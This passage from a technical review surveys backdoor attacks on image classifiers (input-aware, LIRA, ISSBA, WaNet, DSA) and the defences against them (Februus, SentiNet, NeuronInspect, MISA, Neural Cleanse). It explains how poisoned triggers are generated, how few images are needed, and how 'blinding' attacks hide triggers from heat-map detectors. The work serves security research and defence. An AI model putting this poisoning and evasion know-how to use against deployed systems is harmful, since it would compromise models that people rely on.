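Removing a region without repainting it can lower accuracy by as much as 10%, so Februus repaints it with a generative adversarial network, a set of networks trained against each other. During training, a generator fills gaps of random size and position in ordinary photographs, while two other networks learn to distinguish its output from real images. One takes the whole picture as input and the other only the filled region. The photographs don't need labels, so they are easy to collect.

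| Task | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Benign accuracy, before | Benign accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

The classifier also labelled the repainted attack images correctly about as often as clean ones. Doan and colleagues then made the triggers harder to remove. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a traffic sign, Februus still cut the attack success rate to 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because too little of the sign was left to guide the repainting.

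The hardest case was a backdoor that worked only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset. Februus reduced its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues could have reduced it further by removing more of each image, but this would have lowered accuracy somewhat.

Februus added 6 to 30 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues timed SentiNet at about 23 seconds on the face task, whereas Chou and colleagues had estimated 2.5 seconds. Either delay is too long for use in a car.

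### NeuronInspect: comparing heat maps of clean images

Saliency maps can also help before a model is deployed. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) uses clean images to compute a separate map for every label the classifier can return. These maps are simpler than Grad-CAM's and show how much each pixel affects the label's score. For a backdoored label, the map should highlight where the trigger would go, even when the image is clean.

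NeuronInspect measures how much of the image each label's maps highlight, how scattered the highlights are, and how much the maps change from one image to the next. It combines these measurements into one number per label and uses the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse to find labels with unusually low values.

In tests on handwritten digits, the index was between 3.64 and 6.67 for backdoored models and 1.77 for a clean one. On German traffic signs, Huang and colleagues varied the pattern, position and size of the trigger to make 20 backdoored models. NeuronInspect identified the target label in all 20, while Neural Cleanse found it in 13 and mostly missed the larger triggers. NeuronInspect took 54 seconds, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. With a translucent trigger over the whole image, NeuronInspect's index was 2.24, just above the usual cut-off of 2, and Neural Cleanse's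 was 1.44. Each dataset had only one clean model, so these tests provide little evidence about false alarms.

### A trigger that stands out, and a trigger that transfers

SentiNet assumes that the trigger is compact and stands out on the heat map, since otherwise there is nothing useful to cut out. It also assumes that the cut-out region works on other images. Only this second assumption requires a universal trigger, or at least a reusable one.

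The blended Hello Kitty picture is universal but not compact, so a saliency map may have no clear peak. Grad-CAM may easily find a small sticker that works only on the photograph of the dog, but the sticker does not change the labels of other images, so SentiNet passes the photograph as clean. Chou and colleagues acknowledge this and write that patches made for specific images may require a different final test.

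Februus never pastes anything, so it needs only the first assumption. If it removes the dog's sticker and repaints the gap, the classifier should classify the image as a dog, whether or not the sticker would have worked on the truck. An attacker who varies the trigger but keeps it compact should therefore defeat SentiNet but not Februus. To defeat Februus as well, the attacker would have to make the trigger hard to locate, which they could also do with a universal trigger.

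This prediction is plausible, but Doan and colleagues did not test it. They considered only triggers that work on any input, and excluded triggers that resemble adversarial noise. Their closest test was the face backdoor that worked on 50 people, which used one fixed trigger.

NeuronInspect depends on universality in another way, because it looks for a target-label map that stays nearly the same from image to image. Huang and colleagues tested the three properties separately on one traffic-sign model. Persistence across images gave the target label an anomaly index of 2.9 but also flagged two labels that had no backdoor. The other two properties gave indices of 1.73 and 1.36 and detected nothing. Persistence, the most useful of the three signals, would probably weaken if each image had its own trigger in its own place.

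### Triggers that heat maps miss

The assumption that the trigger stands out fails fairly often, even when the trigger is universal. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) trained 409 backdoored models with many kinds of triggers and measured how many triggered images their method, *MISA*, could detect. It resembles SentiNet but uses a finer kind of saliency map, called an attribution map, which divides the credit for a label among the individual pixels by comparing the image with a baseline, such as a black image.

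MISA first checks whether an image's attribution map looks unusual compared with those of clean images. If it does, MISA extracts the features whose values are more than two standard deviations above the mean and inserts them into 100 clean images. It reports a trigger if the predictions for at least half of those images change to the suspect label.

The first column shows MISA's detection results using pixels alone, and the second shows its results when it also used layers inside the network.

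| Trigger | Detected from pixels | Detected with internal layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 5×5 patch | 85.1% | 96.9% |
| 8×8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch at the top | 89.3% | 98.7% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Patch at the bottom | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Spread-out pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Instagram-style photo filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
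| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% |

An 8×8 patch made detection harder, even though it covers only about 6% of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Patches in the centre were also harder to detect, probably because they overlap with the object, where clean images also have high saliency values. Filters and smooth patterns were almost undetectable at the pixel level. But MISA detected 85% of noise triggers from pixels, so a trigger that covers the whole image can still be detected in some cases.

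These figures come from MISA's own attribution maps, and Grad-CAM may detect fewer triggers. When Kiourti and colleagues used Grad-CAM instead on one traffic-sign model with a square trigger, the detection rate fell from 100% to 70.7%. The Grad-CAM maps were so coarse that the extracted region sometimes missed the main part of the trigger.

An incomplete region is a bigger problem for Februus than for SentiNet. If the saliency map covers only half the trigger, SentiNet may still detect the attack, because half a trigger is often enough to change the labels of other images. Februus leaves the other half in the image, where it may still activate the backdoor.

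Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, found this problem when they ran Februus on a face-recognition model with a fairly large Trojan Attack trigger. The attack still succeeded 92.8% of the time. SentiNet had detected 99.2% of attacks on a similar model. When they ran Februus on a second face model, the attack succeeded 3.5% of the time with one trigger in the image, 28.5% with two and 50.9% with three.

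Doan and colleagues had reported only 0.32% for a trigger in several pieces. The accuracy figures also disagree. Februus lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in their tests, but by between 6 and 23 in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Februus needs a suitable threshold and a well-trained repainting network for each task, and researchers who run it as a rival to their own method may not tune it as carefully as Doan and colleagues did. But a defender who doesn't know the size of the trigger could easily make the same tuning mistakes.

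### Looking inside the network

A photo filter alters each photograph differently, but the filtered photographs may still share a few strongly active features inside the network, because the model has learned to give them all the same label. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compute attributions for neurons in internal layers as well as for pixels. Their method, MISA, starts with the pixels and moves through the layers until it finds a trigger. At each internal layer, it performs the pasting test by copying suspicious neuron values from the incoming image into the network's processing of clean images.

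This raised the detection rate for photo filters from 0.3% to 94.0%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on clean models from 2.8% to 14.7%. Some increase is inevitable, since every additional layer is another chance to flag a clean image. The choice of layer also matters. In a test on 23 traffic-sign models, layer 12 alone detected 98.9% of triggered images with 16.0% false alarms, while layer 20 detected almost none.

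MISA takes roughly 91 times as long as classifying the image. On the small networks in these tests, it took between 0.09 and 0.29 seconds per image.

Kiourti and colleagues detected 98.5% of the "dynamic" triggers in their evaluation, but these triggers were not sample-specific. During training, the researchers drew each trigger from a fixed set of patterns and placed it at one of nine positions, regardless of the photograph, and every trigger in the set worked on any image. MISA might detect sample-specific triggers if their different pixel patterns produced the same internal features, but this experiment does not show that they do.

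### Searching from the heat map

Zhou and colleagues keep the trigger in pixel space and use the Grad-CAM heat map as a rough guide to its location. Their evolutionary trigger filter draws a slightly enlarged rectangle around the region where the map exceeds 0.7, then searches inside it for the smallest rectangle that behaves like a trigger.

The search starts with 40 random rectangles, each described by its position, height and width. In every generation, it produces a variant of each rectangle by adding a fraction of the difference between two others, and keeps whichever scores better. The score is

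1000 · flag + 1000 · flips − s²/S

The flag is 1 if covering the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the label, and 0 otherwise. The value of flips is the share of ten clean images that take on the suspect label when the filter pastes the rectangle onto them. The last term penalises size, where s is the area of the rectangle and S is the area of the image.

On a 32×32 photograph with a 2×2 trigger, a rectangle that fits exactly scores almost 2,000. A 20×20 rectangle around the same trigger would lose 400²/1,024, or about 156 points. The search can therefore shrink a loose rectangle without cutting off part of the trigger. It stops after at most 100 generations. A final test pastes the rectangle's contents onto clean images and flags the original image if most of them change to the original image's label.

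The filter reduced the attack success rate to 0% on two models and 0.72% on a third, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It stopped every attack with two or three triggers, and all but 0.38% of those with triggers of random sizes. These results are much better than those of Februus in the same tests, and they suggest that a coarse map is good enough if the defender searches further.

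However, all of these triggers were patches, which suit a search for rectangles. Zhou and colleagues used Nguyen and Tran's sample-specific attack only to test ways of repairing a model. They generated the attacker's triggers themselves, added them to correctly labelled images, and retrained the model, which cut the attack success rate from 98% to zero. The filter did not have to find any of those triggers, and it would probably miss them if they were non-reusable, since both its score and its final test depend on pasting.

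So neither MISA nor the evolutionary filter has been shown to detect a sample-specific trigger.

### Models trained to hide the trigger from the map

An attacker with full control of training can also attack the heat map. Early tests suggested this would be difficult. Chou and colleagues tried to design adversarial patches that fooled a clean model without appearing on its Grad-CAM map, and the best patches did both only about 10% of the time. They could produce almost any map they wanted by making small changes across the whole image, but they did not count this as an attack on SentiNet, which they had designed for small patches.

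Doan and colleagues trained backdoored models to give the trigger little weight on the saliency map. The harder they trained the models to hide the trigger, the less accurate the models became and the less often the trigger worked. The models' average confidence also dropped below 20%, which would itself alert a defender. Kiourti and colleagues likewise expected that an attacker could not hide a trigger from attribution maps and still have it work reliably.

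In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) showed that an attacker can control both the label and the heat map, using what they call a blinding attack. In its most deceptive version, the model gives a triggered image the target label but produces the same heat map as it would without the trigger. For example, the model labels a photograph of a dog "automobile" when a small square is added in the corner, but the map still highlights the dog's head.

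In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the trigger worked almost 100% of the time. Benign accuracy was about 91%, compared with 91.9% before the attack, so the blinded model did not have the weaknesses that Doan and colleagues observed.

Noppel and colleagues then ran SentiNet on the blinded models. With an ordinary backdoor, the region that SentiNet cut out contained much of the trigger, and its two measures separated triggered images from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy. With the blinding attack, the region contained virtually none of the trigger, and accuracy was at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. This test favoured the defence, because Noppel and colleagues trained the final classifier on both triggered and clean images, while a real SentiNet user would have only clean ones. They report that the attack also bypasses Februus.

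The trigger in this experiment was a universal 4×4 patch, the kind that SentiNet should catch. The patch would probably have changed the labels of other images if SentiNet had pasted it on them, but SentiNet never selected it. A saliency defence can therefore fail completely even when the trigger is the same for every image.

A defender might counter this attack by comparing maps from several explanation methods, because a model trained to fool one method usually did not fool the others. An attacker who expected this could try to fool several methods at once, which Noppel and colleagues consider possible but did not test. A defender could also rely less on the map. Zhou and colleagues say their evolutionary search can work without Grad-CAM, which they use mainly to save time. Searching the whole image might then find a patch that the map does not show, because the search scores each rectangle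 by its effect on the model's labels.

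## How sample-specific triggers are built

To plant a sample-specific backdoor, an attacker needs a procedure that makes a trigger for any photograph and a classifier that responds to those triggers even on photographs it was not trained on.

Several published attacks build sample-specific triggers. They differ in how closely each trigger is tied to its image, and in whether the attacker has to run the training or only supply some of the training images.

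### Two definitions

Li and colleagues define a sample-specific attack by its triggers alone. Let G be the function that turns a clean image into a poisoned one, and let T(G(x)) be the trigger in the poisoned version of x. The attack is sample-specific if

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ))

for every pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ. This is a weak condition. Two triggers count as different even if they differ by one shade in one pixel. The classifier does not appear in the definition, so it makes no difference whether a trigger made for a dog also works on a truck.

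Whether an attack is sample-specific also depends on what counts as the trigger. Li and colleagues class the blended attack as universal because they treat the added picture as its trigger, and that picture is the same for every input.

Nguyen and Tran define their attack in two steps. An attack is input-aware if the trigger is a function of the clean image, t = g(x). Read literally, this includes the white square, since a function can return the same output for every input. The second step excludes it. An input-aware attack is strict if it also meets two conditions, diversity and non-reusability. Diversity means that there is some number ε above zero for which

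‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε

for every pair of images, where the double bars measure the distance between two images or two triggers. Non-reusability means that

f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ

for every pair, where B(x, t) is the image x with the trigger t stamped on it. In other words, the classifier still labels a truck "truck" when the truck carries the dog's trigger.

On a finite set of images, diversity is equivalent to the condition of Li and colleagues. If no two triggers are identical, the smallest of the ratios is above zero, and any ε below it satisfies the definition. Diversity would be stronger only if the definition fixed ε in advance.

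The real difference between the definitions is therefore non-reusability, which depends on the classifier as well as the triggers, so the same generator could satisfy it with one classifier and violate it with another. Non-reusability is also a condition on every pair of images, while experimental results are percentages. No attack in this literature meets it exactly, if only because even a clean classifier mislabels some images.

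Researchers use "dynamic" both for sample-specific triggers and for triggers that vary at random. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) presented three attacks of the second kind. In the simplest, the attacker draws a new random patch for each image and puts it at a random position. In the other two, a generator network makes the patch, from random noise in one and from noise and the target label in the other. The generator never receives the image, and the classifier learns to treat any of these patches as a trigger on any image.

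The attacks worked on nearly 100% of triggered images, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoored models were about 92% accurate, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. Their triggers differ from one image to the next, which is Li and colleagues' only requirement for sample-specific triggers. But the attacks are not input-aware, because the triggers are not functions of the image.

### Training the generator and the classifier together

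Nguyen and Tran try to meet the strict definition with an attacker who has full control of training. Their generator network compresses an image into a short summary, then expands the summary into a pattern. The attacker stamps this pattern on the image with the usual formula, using a mask settled before the main training begins.

The generator and the classifier then learn together. For each training image, the procedure picks one of three modes at random. If x is a photograph of a dog, x' is a randomly chosen photograph of a truck, and the target label c is "airplane", the modes are:

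| Mode | What the classifier receives | Label it should return | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The dog | Dog | loss(f(x), y) |
| Attack | The dog with its own trigger | Airplane | loss(f(B(x, g(x))), c) |
| Cross-trigger | The dog with the truck's trigger | Dog | loss(f(B(x, g(x'))), y) |

The clean loss term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the attack term plants the backdoor. The cross-trigger term penalises the classifier for responding to a trigger made for another image. Without it, the classifier can learn to treat anything the generator produces as a trigger, so a trigger made for one image also works on others.

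A further term, the diversity loss, keeps the generator from making the same pattern for every image:

‖x − x'‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x')‖

The diversity loss is the reciprocal of the ratio in the definition. If two photographs are a distance of 10 apart and their triggers are 5 apart, the loss is 2. If the triggers are only 0.1 apart, it is 100. Because the distance between the photographs is in the numerator, similar photographs are penalised less for having similar triggers. The total loss is the classification loss plus a weighted diversity loss.

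The cross-trigger and diversity terms depend on each other. If the generator makes the same pattern for every image, the dog with its own trigger and the dog with the truck's trigger are identical, but training assigns them different labels. This happened when Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity loss on CIFAR-10, and accuracy in all three modes stayed at 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes.

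With all the terms in place, they obtained these results on test images:

| Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

Neither the test photographs nor their triggers were in the training data, so the classifier had learned a general relation between images and triggers. The attack succeeds as often as one that uses a white square as its trigger, and Nguyen and Tran report no loss of accuracy on clean images.

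A trigger made for one image usually fails to activate the backdoor on another. On CIFAR-10, another image's trigger lowers accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points, to 88.16%, so a borrowed trigger can activate the backdoor on at most about 12% of images. The attacker can adjust how reusable the triggers are by changing the share of training images in cross-trigger mode. When Nguyen and Tran raised this share from 2.5% to 50%, cross-trigger accuracy rose from about 80% to 93%.

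The attack has practical drawbacks. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that the patterns look unnatural, so anyone who inspects a triggered image will probably notice them. The attacker also needs the image before computing its trigger. A universal trigger can be a sticker on a stop sign, but an attacker can't prepare a sample-specific trigger for the sign without knowing exactly which picture a passing car's camera will take. Sample-specific triggers are better suited to attackers who submit image files, for example to a face-recognition service.

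### LIRA: the same idea with a limit on visibility

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, also train a generator and a classifier together, but they limit how much the trigger can change any pixel. (This Doan is not the one who led the work on Februus.) The triggered image is

T(x) = x + g(x), with |g(x)| ≤ ε at every pixel

In the experiments, ε was 0.005, or half a percent of the range from black to white. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise its error on clean and triggered images, weighted equally. It adjusts the generator to minimise only the error on triggered images, which pushes the generator towards whatever faint change currently works best on this classifier.

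Training the generator and classifier at the same time can be unstable because each network's progress changes the other's task. Doan, Lao and colleagues therefore update the generator only at intervals, then freeze it and continue training the classifier alone.

The attack success rate was 100% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy on clean images was about the same as without a backdoor. Doan, Lao and colleagues also asked 40 people who knew how the attack worked to tell 25 photographs of road signs from their triggered copies. They were wrong 50.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

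LIRA has features of both a backdoor and an adversarial perturbation, because its generator learns to exploit weaknesses in the classifier while training deepens them.

Like the input-aware attack, LIRA requires full control of training, but its objective has no cross-trigger or diversity term. The generator receives the image, so triggers can vary from image to image, although nothing in training stops a trigger made for one image from working on others.

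### ISSBA: one string hidden in every image

Li and colleagues designed their attack for someone who can only contribute data. This attacker can't adjust the classifier to suit the triggers, so they need triggers that an ordinary classifier will learn by itself.

The attack is usually called ISSBA, for invisible sample-specific backdoor attack, and borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other data. An encoder network takes a photograph and a short string and returns a nearly identical photograph with the string hidden in it as faint noise. A decoder network recovers the string. The two networks are trained together to reduce both errors in the recovered string and visible differences between the two photographs.

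The attacker then uses the encoder to hide the same string, such as the name of the target label, in every image they poison. The encoder fits the noise to each image, so a photograph of a dog and one of a truck get different noise. When the victim trains a classifier on these images in the normal way, the classifier learns to associate the hidden string with the target label.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes of ImageNet and on photographs of 100 celebrities, poisoning 10% of the training images:

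| Attack | Success rate, ImageNet | Benign accuracy, ImageNet | Success rate, faces | Benign accuracy, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 85.8% | – | 97.3% |
| Visible square | 99.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Blended square | 95.8% | 85.1% | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| ISSBA | 99.5% | 85.5% | 100% | 96.5% |

ISSBA worked as well as a visible square trigger and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 2% of the images poisoned, its success rate was still above 95% on both datasets.

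The ImageNet subset has 100,000 training images, or 500 per class. Poisoning 10% of them adds about 10,000 images to the target class, roughly twenty times the number of genuine ones. Even at 2%, poisoned images outnumber genuine ones in that class four to one. A trainer who counted the images in each class would notice the excess, however well the attacker had hidden the noise.

The noise is also less faint than "invisible" suggests. On ImageNet, the largest pixel change in each image averaged about 83 on a 0–255 scale, compared with 23 for the blended square and 236 for the visible one. Li and colleagues argue that their images still look natural, while the blended square is easy to see on a dark background. This is plausible because people notice a square more readily than scattered noise.

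The encoder works well outside the dataset it was trained on. An encoder trained on faces gave a 99.4% attack success rate on the ImageNet classifier. The attack also worked on nearly 100% of both photographs from an unrelated collection and images of random noise.

Random-noise images depict nothing, so the result on them means that the classifier cannot be checking whether the trigger matches the picture, as the input-aware classifier has to. It has probably learned to detect the string or some other trace that the encoder leaves in every image. ISSBA meets the definition of Li and colleagues, but that definition is not strict, and on faces most triggers still work when moved to another person's photograph.

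### Triggers left behind by a denoising network

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, also assume that the attacker can only poison data, but they make the trigger from the photograph's own features. In one version, they colour the edges of objects dark red, then pass the picture through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore damaged images. The autoencoder removes the red lines imperfectly, and the remaining traces are the trigger. Other versions mark the corners in the picture or mix in an image of random noise.

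With 10% of the training images poisoned, all three versions had success rates above 99.8% on 200 classes of ImageNet and on photographs of 155 celebrities. With 1% poisoned, the rates were between 93.7% and 95.1% on ImageNet and at least 99.5% on the faces. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

These images also differ measurably from the originals. Structural similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical pictures, was about 0.73 on ImageNet, compared with 0.84 for a blended attack. The new attack scored better on other measures.

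Networks that restore images often leave them slightly smoother, and the classifier may have learned to recognise this smoothness rather than edges or corners. That would explain why three quite different features work almost equally well. It would also fit the finding that a trigger almost never works on another image. If an attacker takes the difference between a photograph of a dog and its smoothed copy and adds it to a photograph of a truck, the truck gains faint outlines of a dog but doesn't become smoother.

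If so, triggers can be non-reusable even though every triggered image shares a simple property. The definition of a strict attack rules out triggers that work when copied from one image to another, but it allows triggers to be made by a common method.

### WaNet: one warp for every image

WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is an attack that bends images slightly. The attacker starts with a coarse grid of points, shifts each point by a small random amount, and smooths the shifts into a map that covers the whole image. This map, called the warping field, specifies where in the original each pixel of the new image gets its value. The attacker applies the same field to every image, both in training and in the attack.

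The same warp changes the pixels differently in each image. Suppose it shifts one area by half a pixel, so that each pixel becomes the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. A row with the values 100, 100, 200, 200 becomes 100, 150, 200, 200, so its second pixel gets brighter. If the row is 200, 200, 100, 100, it becomes 200, 150, 100, 100, and the same pixel gets darker. An area of uniform colour, such as a plain blue sky, doesn't change.

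WaNet is therefore an intermediate case. Its warping field is universal but the resulting change to the pixels is sample-specific, so the classification depends on which of the two is considered the trigger. Zhang and colleagues list WaNet as sample-specific. The blended Hello Kitty also changes each image differently, but it fits the stamping formula, with one mask and one pattern for all images. No single mask and pattern can reproduce a warp, because the new value of a pixel depends on its neighbours.

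Nguyen and Tran again assume full control of training. They found that a classifier trained only on clean and warped images learned to detect small pixel-level side effects of warping instead of the warp itself. They therefore added a "noise" mode, which trains the classifier to label images with randomly altered warps correctly. This mode resembles the cross-trigger mode of their earlier attack, but instead of tying each trigger to one image, it ties the backdoor to one particular warp that works on every image.

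The attack succeeded on 98.8% to 99.9% of images across four datasets. With random warps, accuracy was at most 2.3 percentage points lower than on clean images, so the classifier had learned to distinguish the attacker's warp from random ones. The choice of warp hardly mattered to the success rate. Eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different warping field, averaged 99.4% with very little variation.

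People were wrong about 28% of the WaNet images in a road-sign test that the LIRA team later repeated, compared with at most 7.7% for older attacks. The warp was most noticeable on round signs, which were no longer quite round. Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The attack still worked on 96% of them, though the attacker had to warp each image before displaying it.

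### How many images the attacker has to poison

An attacker who runs the training can use as many triggered images as they like. The number matters a lot for an attacker who only contributes data, and some sample-specific triggers need more triggered images than a simple patch does.

*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, reports much weaker results for ISSBA and WaNet than their inventors do. At the highest poisoning rate tested, ISSBA had a success rate of 90% and WaNet 59%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, they reached at most 50% and 12%. The victims in these experiments adapted a model that someone else had already trained (transfer learning), which may have made the backdoors harder to plant. The comparison is also a little unfair to WaNet, because its inventors assumed an attacker who controls training. As Zhang and colleagues point out, WaNet alters 30% of the training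 images, counting those in noise mode, and few data contributors could alter that many.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, found a similar pattern for ISSBA when they trained classifiers on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The last row of the table is their own attack, the density-aware sample-specific attack:

| Attack | Success with 5% poisoned | With 1% poisoned | With 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
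| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| ISSBA | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| DSA | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10 (250 images) is enough to teach a classifier a fixed patch, but at that rate ISSBA works only about half the time. The figures for Tiny ImageNet are almost the same. ISSBA does better on traffic signs (86.2%) and works perfectly on handwritten digits.

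DSA's triggers, like ISSBA's, are faint and vary with the image, yet they work with 250 images, so these properties alone don't make a trigger hard to learn. ISSBA's triggers may be harder to learn because its encoder is trained only to hide a string, not to make the trigger easy for a classifier to detect. DSA's generator is trained with the help of a classifier that the attacker has trained on clean data.

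### DSA: moving images to where clean ones are rare

DSA starts from the question of what a classifier should learn from poisoned data if it learns as well as possible. Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, meaning how common images like x are in ordinary data, and let q(x) be the density of triggered images there. Let ρ be the share of the training data that the attacker has poisoned. At a point where a clean classifier would never return the target label, the best possible classifier for the poisoned data gives that label the probability

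ρ·q(x) / ((1 − ρ)·p(x) + ρ·q(x))

Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the data. If triggered and clean images have the same density at x, the target label gets a probability of only 1%, because 99% of the images there are clean. If triggered images are 99 times as dense there, the probability is 50%, and if they are 1,000 times as dense, it is 91%. So an attacker with few poisoned images does better with triggers that move images to regions where clean ones are very rare. This also protects benign accuracy, because the classifier's behaviour changes mainly in those regions.

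Wang, Li and Wong turn these two aims into a loss for the generator. One term measures how much the poisoning raises the probability of the target label on clean images, and the other measures how often triggered images do not receive that label. Both terms depend on the ratio of the two densities, which is unknown, so a separate network estimates it. Because the ratio changes whenever the generator does, training alternates between the two networks. The trigger can change each pixel by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

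The attacker needs clean data and a classifier of their own, but no access to the victim's model or training. The classifier need not be good; when Wang, Li and Wong used a very small network on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. Across four datasets, they poisoned between 0.5% and 5% of the data and achieved success rates between 97.8% and 100%. They designed DSA mainly to survive retraining by a defender trying to remove the backdoor. They argue that, for this purpose, the position of the triggered images matters more than the faintness of the trigger.

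They also ran LIRA on CIFAR-10 and got a success rate of 95.2%, compared with the 100% its inventors reported, and a clean accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 94%.

Some of DSA's success may come from its triggers acting as adversarial perturbations rather than from the backdoor. Its loss also rewards triggers that make the attacker's clean classifier return the target label, as an adversarial perturbation would. Changes of 4 per pixel are often enough to fool an undefended classifier, and perturbations made for one model often work on another. Measuring how often DSA's triggers fool a clean copy of the victim's model would separate the two effects.

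DSA's generator computes each trigger from the image, so the attack is input-aware, but like LIRA it has no loss term that penalises reuse of a trigger across images. Among attacks that train a trigger generator, only the input-aware dynamic attack explicitly trains the classifier to reject a trigger made for another image.

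## Why the defences fail, and whether sample-specificity is the cause

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on their input-aware models for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all three, so Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the trigger varying between images, and Li et al. and Zhang et al. explain their own results similarly.

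This is plausible, given how the search works, but the inventors' own measurements do not all fit the explanation.

### What Neural Cleanse returned

Li and colleagues compared ISSBA, their hidden-string attack, with attacks that used a visible square or a blended square as the trigger. In an 18-layer network, ISSBA had the lowest anomaly index of the three on both ImageNet and face images. The patterns that Neural Cleanse rebuilt for the two square triggers contained something like a square in the correct corner, while those for ISSBA looked meaningless.

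The meaningless patterns are weaker evidence than the low index. Each ISSBA image carries different noise, so there is no single pattern for a rebuilt trigger to resemble. A rebuilt trigger can also activate a backdoor without resembling the original trigger, as it did in the Trojan Attack models. Li and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and did not report how often the patterns activated the backdoor.

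On face images, with a second network, VGG-16, ISSBA had the highest index of the three attacks. Li and colleagues still count this as evasion because the rebuilt pattern was meaningless. That makes sense if the defender wants to repair the model, but a defender who is only deciding whether to reject it needs the index, not the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also got mixed results. On ImageNet, all three versions of their denoising attack had a lower index than a clean model, while older attacks had a higher one. On faces, Neural Cleanse flagged the clean model as well as their backdoored ones, so that test is weak evidence about the attack.

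Neural Cleanse's failure to detect a backdoor is informative only if it detects an ordinary patch in the same network. Qiu and colleagues found that it often misses even small, fixed patches. All three attack papers include a patch attack for comparison, which makes their results more convincing than a low anomaly index alone.

### Heat maps instead of detection rates

There is less evidence about saliency defences. Nguyen and Tran show Grad-CAM maps of four triggered traffic signs, one for each of three earlier attacks and one for their own input-aware attack. The maps for the earlier attacks highlight the trigger, while the map for the input-aware attack spreads over the image. Nguyen and Tran suggest that the network has to compare the trigger with the image, so both matter equally to the label.

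Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also rely on visual evidence. Grad-CAM missed the trigger regions in ISSBA images, and its heat maps of Zhang and colleagues' images resembled those of clean images. Both teams conclude that their attacks defeat SentiNet, which they describe as comparing the heat maps of different images. But none of the three teams ran SentiNet's pasting test, so none reports a detection rate.

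*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a comparison of defences by other researchers, ran SentiNet in full on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, using four fixed triggers and 4,000 test images per dataset, half of them triggered. SentiNet's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was between 93% and 94% on both datasets. SentiNet therefore works well on the triggers it was designed for, and its failures on other triggers need an explanation.

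Some failures happen because Grad-CAM cannot find the trigger. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested SentiNet on backdoors in visual prompts, which are learned pixel patterns that users add to images to adapt a pretrained model to a new task. With CLIP, a model that matches images with text, SentiNet accepted 35.2% of triggered images as clean. In all of these images, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately.

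Other failures happen because the trigger does not transfer to images from other classes. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) describes a backdoor in a traffic-sign model whose trigger works only on images from a chosen source class. To test the pasting step by itself, the researchers skipped Grad-CAM and gave SentiNet the exact trigger as its cut-out. SentiNet still could not separate triggered images from clean ones, because the trigger rarely changed the labels of images from other classes.

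Non-reusable triggers should defeat the pasting step for the same reason.

### The same attack with reusable triggers

Nguyen and Tran also trained a version of their CIFAR-10 model without the cross-trigger mode, which normally teaches the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. The generator still computed a separate trigger from each image, and the diversity loss still pushed those triggers apart, but the classifier's accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger fell to about 10%. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class anyway, so this is the accuracy we would expect if those triggers worked on nearly every image.

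Neural Cleanse caught this model easily, with an anomaly index of 9.43.

This is the best evidence about the cause because it compares two versions of the same attack. Both are sample-specific as Li and colleagues define it, but only the version with non-reusable triggers evaded Neural Cleanse, so varying the trigger between samples was not enough to protect the attack. If the trigger made for an image of a dog also works on images of trucks and frogs, it is close to a universal trigger, and Neural Cleanse needs to find only one such pattern.

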